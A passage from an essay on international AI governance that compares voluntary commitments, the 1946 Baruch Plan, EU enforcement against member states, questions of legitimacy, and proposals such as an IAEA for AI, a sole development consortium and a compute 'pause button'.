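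Promises can also give a government a reason not to legislate. Trump presented the 2026 accord as evidence that companies were policing themselves. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the meeting let the government show concern without giving up its view that regulation holds back innovation. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, but in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that safety had so far made little progress in federal politics.

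Voluntary commitments seem to affect the content of laws more than whether governments pass them. California and the EU wanted binding rules and could use the companies' frameworks as a starting point. The Trump administration, which was reluctant to regulate, could point to the accord instead. Amodei now argues that federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. If Congress wrote weak promises into law and barred states from going further, those promises would displace stronger rules.

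SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. If the authorities caught nine violations in ten, the expected fine would be at most $900,000. The fine would then deter a company that kept its gains only from violations worth less than that, a very small sum for a frontier AI company. A company can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less or using vaguer words. Lawmakers can prevent this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU code partly does, but companies are then no longer free to choose their own commitments.

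## Whether a global authority would enforce better

Treaties, trade clubs, secure chips and voluntary promises all leave a powerful state a way to refuse. In theory, a global authority would take that choice away. The United States proposed something close to one for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and it would license and inspect the rest. It alone would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, because its staff had to know enough to recognise a secret bomb project.

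Baruch argued that ownership would simplify inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The Spectator (1946) accepted this reasoning but pointed out that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights.

The plan built on an earlier report by consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants wanted the authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the system collapsed.

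Baruch added penalties, which had to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He wanted to prevent delay because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. He did not propose an army for the authority, so UN members would have had to punish violators themselves. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but in private called the clause on the veto "unrealistic".

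Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. It would have banned atomic weapons and required that existing ones, all of them American, be destroyed within three months. Each country would have punished violations under its own law, and the veto would have stayed. Gromyko later said the Soviet Union could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI's *International control*.

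The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. The plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States went on making bombs. Inspectors could have located targets for an American attack. The United States and its allies also held most of the votes at the UN, and a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, predicted that any controlling body would in practice be American.

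Better terms might not have won Soviet support. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, shows that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

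Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. By mid-1946 American officials had lost hope of an agreement and were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better-informed policymaking would not have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

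Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson for AI. A proposal that would normally seem naive became the official policy of the only country with nuclear weapons, and even some hard-headed officials supported it for a while. They warn against reading too much into a single case, since AI differs in ways that could make agreement harder or easier. It is harder because private companies develop AI, its dangers are less visible, and its strategic value has no obvious ceiling, whereas more nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. It is easier because today's great powers know more about each other and their interests conflict less completely.

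The episode also tests Chatham House's expectation that a crisis could make strong AI governance possible. A world war and the destruction of two cities were about as severe a shock as any government could imagine, yet they produced a serious proposal but no agreement. Chatham House cites milder crises. The Chernobyl accident led to new nuclear safety rules and the 2008 financial crisis to tighter banking regulation, but neither reform required a great power to give up a weapon.

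### What an authority could do that states cannot

The best-known argument for much stronger global governance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. It might let small groups kill millions, or it might give states an overwhelming reason to strike first or to keep doing something that ruins everyone.

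Bostrom thinks two gaps leave the world exposed to "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests push them to defect. A general defence against black balls would have to close both gaps. Bostrom counts this as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, though other considerations could outweigh it, and the argument depends on such a technology being possible to invent.

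An authority would also cover every state. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* uses this point to argue against Amodei's preference for a group of democratic states, because the risks extend beyond the group's borders. Suppose 20 states stay outside an agreement and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 18 per cent in a year and 87 per cent in ten years. Covering every state matters less while only two countries can build the most advanced systems, and more as the technology spreads.

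Finally, an authority could stop states from waiting for each other to punish a violator. In the earlier example, punishment imposed a total loss of 15 and brought each of nine states a benefit of 5. An authority could divide the loss equally among all nine, and none could avoid its share. Each would lose about 1.7 and gain 5, leaving it about 3.3 ahead.

### Despotism, capture and mistakes without an exit

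Immanuel Kant warned in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good before it collapses into anarchy. According to *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state*, Pauline Kleingeld and Arthur Ripstein think he opposed only a world state created by conquest. The article argues that violent origins can't be the whole explanation, because Kant accepted that ordinary states usually began in violence too.

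Kant's objection would apply to a global AI authority that states joined freely if the danger is size and distance, but not if it is conquest. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, denies that a world government has to be a tyranny. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically nobody in the current debate wants a central world government with a state's powers of coercion. Most liberal theorists would still accept global institutions that limit sovereignty considerably.

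A narrower worry is capture, in which the companies or states that an authority regulates come to control it. An AI authority would need experts and computing power that are concentrated in a few companies. SCSP, an American think tank, proposed an international AI forum funded mostly by governments, because even the appearance that companies had bought influence would ruin it. Public money doesn't remove the problem if most of the qualified staff come from the companies and expect to return to them.

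A single authority's mistakes would also apply everywhere. Suppose each regulator has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious error. With ten independent regulators, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one errs, but almost no chance that all ten do. With one authority, there is a 10 per cent chance of an error that affects every country. The single authority is therefore safer if one lapse anywhere could cause a global disaster, but ten regulators are safer if the danger is a bad rule that applies everywhere, such as a ban on a valuable medical use. With ten regulators, countries with the ban could see the benefits in countries without it.

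Citizens of a badly governed country can sometimes move abroad, and a state can leave a bad treaty, but neither could escape a true global authority. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. If Hanson is right about the trend, creating a global authority would mean accepting a permanent risk of misrule to prevent a danger that might never arise.

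### Who would arm the authority?

Both sides assume that the authority could compel a great power. To do that, it would need strength that at first only states could provide.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 40 per cent of the world's military strength, China 30 per cent and all other states together 30 per cent. If every state gives a share *f* of its forces to a global authority, the authority has 100*f* and the United States keeps 40(1 − *f*). The authority is stronger than the United States if *f* is above 29 per cent. But the American contingent might refuse to fight its own country. If it rejoined the US forces, the authority would have 60*f* and the United States 40, so *f* would have to be above two-thirds. Nuclear weapons would make enforcement harder still, because a state that kept a few dozen of them could deter a much stronger opponent.

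A great power that agreed to disarm enough for a global authority to coerce it would already have accepted most of what the authority was supposed to force on it. An authority without forces of its own would have to ask its members to impose sanctions, withhold chips or threaten war, which raises the same doubts about whether they will act as enforcement without a global authority.

In 1946, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, criticized Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto. They argued that it would change nothing, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, although it took up much of the negotiation.

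Some Americans wanted to establish a global authority by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States had about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to be sure of success, and did not know where many of the targets were. Kant's critics and defenders also both expect an authority founded this way to go wrong.

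National governments face a version of this circularity too, so it does not rule out a global authority. No government is stronger than all its citizens together. It rules because soldiers and officials obey, and each obeys partly because they expect the others to. A global authority could in principle rest on shared expectations as well. But a country does not usually contain one citizen with 40 per cent of its military strength, whose refusal alone can change what everyone else expects.

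An AI authority might also coerce states without an army, by controlling something every developer needs. It could run the chip factories or hold the license keys that chips need to operate. But the state where a factory is located could seize it, which is the offence Baruch feared most. Keys are harder to seize, but a state that makes its own chips wouldn't need them.

An AI authority that built the most capable systems might gain a decisive advantage of its own, and could then compel even its founders. Nuclear technology did not offer this option, although Baruch wanted his proposed authority to lead the world in nuclear knowledge. Such an advantage would make the authority strong enough to enforce its rules, but it would also make every objection about despotism, capture and error far more serious, because the members could no longer take back the power they had given it. The founders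 would presumably foresee this and insist on a veto or an off-switch, which would make the authority depend on their consent again.

### How the European Union makes states obey

The European Union is the best evidence that a body without an army can enforce law on states. If the European Commission thinks a member has broken EU law, it sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion. After that, it can take the member to the Court of Justice. If the member ignores the judgment, the court can fine it a lump sum, a daily amount or both.

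In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day until it complied with an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU payments due to Hungary. The court had also fined Poland €1 million a day in 2021 over a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland replaced the chamber in 2022, but the Commission released most of its blocked funds only after voters had elected a new government.

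Several conditions made this possible. Most importantly, national courts apply EU law themselves. The Court of Justice ruled in 1963 that individuals could rely on European law in national courts, and in 1964 that it took precedence over national law. A company can therefore sue its own government at home, and a government that disobeys often has to defy its own judges. Members also value the common market, many receive large payments that the Commission can withhold, and no member is strong enough to dominate the rest. Most have relied on the same military alliance for protection.

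The European project's beginnings resemble a compute agreement more than its present form does. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, partly so that France and Germany could not secretly arm against each other. West Germany had a strong reason to accept, because joining gave it equal status and the alternative was continued Allied control over the industries of the Ruhr. China and the United States, however, would both lose status by accepting an authority above them.

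Even the EU has treated large members more gently. France and Germany both broke the limit on budget deficits, and in November 2003 the other finance ministers let the penalty procedure against them lapse. The Court of Justice annulled part of that decision, but neither country paid a fine, and EU members loosened the rules in 2005.

The role of national courts would be the hardest part to copy. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts did not have to apply that ruling unless Congress made it domestic law, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, so they are unlikely to enforce an international limit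 against the party's wishes.

The fines would not work as well for AI either. Hungary's penalty comes to €565 million in the first year, a painful amount in a dispute over asylum policy but trivial compared with the value of a lead in AI. A global authority could instead withhold chips or access to shared computing clusters, much as the Commission withholds funds. That could work on dozens of countries, but not on the United States and China, which matter most.

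### What would give it the right to rule

Legitimacy can mean either a body's right to rule, which philosophers mostly study, or people's belief that it has that right, which political scientists mostly study. An AI authority might claim the right to rule on four grounds, but each has problems.

| Ground | What it requires | Difficulty for an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of states | Every state bound by the rules has agreed to them | Some governments do not represent their people, and weak states may have no real choice |
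| Democratic control | The people affected can influence and remove those who decide | There is no world electorate, and any voting rule favours somebody |
| Fair procedure | Decisions are open, reasoned and open to appeal | Evidence about AI is often secret for good reasons |
| Results | The body makes people safer or better off | Nobody can observe the disaster that a rule prevented |

The voting rule alone would be a serious problem for a global authority. If each state has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu has about 140,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India. If votes are proportional to population, India and China hold more than a third of them. If votes are proportional to AI capacity, the United States and China decide nearly everything.

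In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane combine several of these grounds. In their view, a global institution has the right to rule if it has the continuing consent of democratic states, does not persist in serious injustice, provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and keeps to its own procedures and goals. It must also publish enough information for outsiders to challenge it. They do not require a world democracy, which they consider out of reach, or perfect justice.

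Because their standard counts the consent of democratic states, an AI authority could in principle be legitimate without China's agreement. But it couldn't do its job without China's participation, so the standard isn't enough to determine whom the founders need to persuade.

Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities it maintains, because it forces them to obey and claims to act in their name. He thinks ordinary international organisations, which governments create by bargaining, do not owe people that much. On this reasoning, an AI inspectorate modelled on nuclear inspections would need only modest legitimacy, while an authority that could shut down a country's computers would begin to owe that country's citizens what a state owes them.

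Nagel also suggests that global institutions may become legitimate only after they are established. Powerful states would first build them to serve their own interests, and other people would then struggle to make them fairer, as subjects once did with kings. The Security Council fits this pattern fairly well, though its permanent members still have their vetoes after eighty years. An AI authority might be even harder to reform if its first rules were built into hardware.

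Eva Erman and Markus Furendal (2022) apply these questions to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They object to judging AI governance only by its outcomes, because a body can produce good outcomes while giving the people it governs no say. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and find that much of today's global AI governance falls short of it. They would also reserve certain kinds of decisions for humans, which would limit how far an authority could rely on AI to make up for its shortage of experts.

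### Does legitimacy make anyone comply?

There is good evidence that legitimacy affects obedience within a country. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief mattered more than how likely they thought punishment was. But Tyler asked about offences such as speeding and littering, and he relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

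A rule's legitimacy should not be expected to secure compliance from a government that believes its survival depends on AI. A leader may break a rule they consider legitimate or, because inspectors are watching, comply with one that nobody respects. When a great power is tempted by a decisive advantage, legitimacy mostly justifies demanding that it comply.

Legitimacy may matter more for the states that have to carry out the punishment. In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya, which had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country, but the United States and Britain refused. Many African governments came to see the sanctions as unfair. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying them that September unless the United States and Britain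 accepted such a trial. They did so in August, and Libya surrendered the suspects the following April.

The Council's legal powers had not changed, but it was losing the cooperation that made them effective. An AI authority would run the same risk, because it would need chip-making countries to refuse sales, banks to stop payments and neighbours to search cargo. If the countries involved thought the rules existed to protect an American or Chinese lead, some would ignore violations.

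### Who decides, who inspects and who punishes

Most current proposals for AI institutions stop well short of a global authority. The review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven models, from building scientific consensus to sharing benefits. Enforcing standards or restrictions is only one of the seven.

The most popular comparison is with the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes one version, in which an international agency would harmonise and monitor national rules on frontier AI, and a separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules. It also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry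 out frontier training runs together.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from trying. The review of options in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* notes that a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring, for the reason Baruch gave, but may erode sovereignty. The same study finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and concludes that it is too early to say which approach to AI is most feasible.

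*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a worldwide system that would stop training runs above a set amount of computing. The system would divide the work as a tax system does, where legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. Rules would set the limits. Capped or licensed chips and checks on buyers would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would examine supply chains and computing records afterwards. When a model matched earlier performance with less computing, experts would lower the limit.

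| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The authority, within its treaty | The authority | UN members, without a veto |
| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | National regulators, under harmonised rules | The agency monitors national systems | States that supply chips |
| Sole consortium (MAGIC) | The consortium's members | Mainly the members | The members, by enforcing the ban |
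| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Governments, advised by experts | Auditors and supply-chain inspectors | The chips themselves, and regulators who fine or seize |

In every row except the last, states punish violators. The pause button partly avoids the need for punishment by preventing violations, but Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will or the mature technology it needs. None of the designs includes a way to compel a great power that refuses from the start. Scher and colleagues at least acknowledge this in their draft treaty by leaving the United States and China to act against each other.

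Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. If so, inspections could start before anyone agrees on who should punish violations. An audit would give other governments evidence to act on, but could not oblige them to act.

### One body or many

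Other scholars doubt that a single institution is the right aim. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, funds, development banks and city networks. Different bodies can work on different problems, small groups of countries can act before the rest, and the system can begin without a treaty.

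Klein and Patrick also name the drawbacks: nobody is responsible for gaps or duplicated work, and a dissatisfied country can turn to a friendlier forum or found its own. China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led Pax Silica already look like an example of the second.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) makes a more enthusiastic case for governance without a central body. It compares good AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. No central body governs the internet, and technical organisations set its standards with little government involvement. The paper concedes that the internet's openness also spread harmful content and left security problems that engineers had to fix later.

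The argument for having several bodies is persuasive for research, technical standards and help for poorer countries, where duplicated work does little harm. It is much less persuasive for a limit on training. If three bodies could each license a large training run, developers could go to the most lenient one, whose rules would set the real limit. Extra inspectors would still help, because a violator would have to deceive all of them.

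Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) compare centralised and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* A central body has more political weight, avoids duplicated work and makes it harder to shop for a lenient forum. But it can be slow to react to new technology, and it has to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They conclude that whether to centralise depends on the details of the design, and that locking in a poor central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

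Their conclusion suggests centralising only the tasks that fail when several bodies do them separately. A chip register is a good candidate. If the American and Chinese camps kept separate registers, a company in one camp could sell 50,000 chips to a buyer in the other, and each camp could assume that the other was counting them. A single register would prevent this without any power to punish, and states could replace its managers if they did the job badly. If states gave a global authority control over what every chip in the world may compute, they would find that control far harder to take back.
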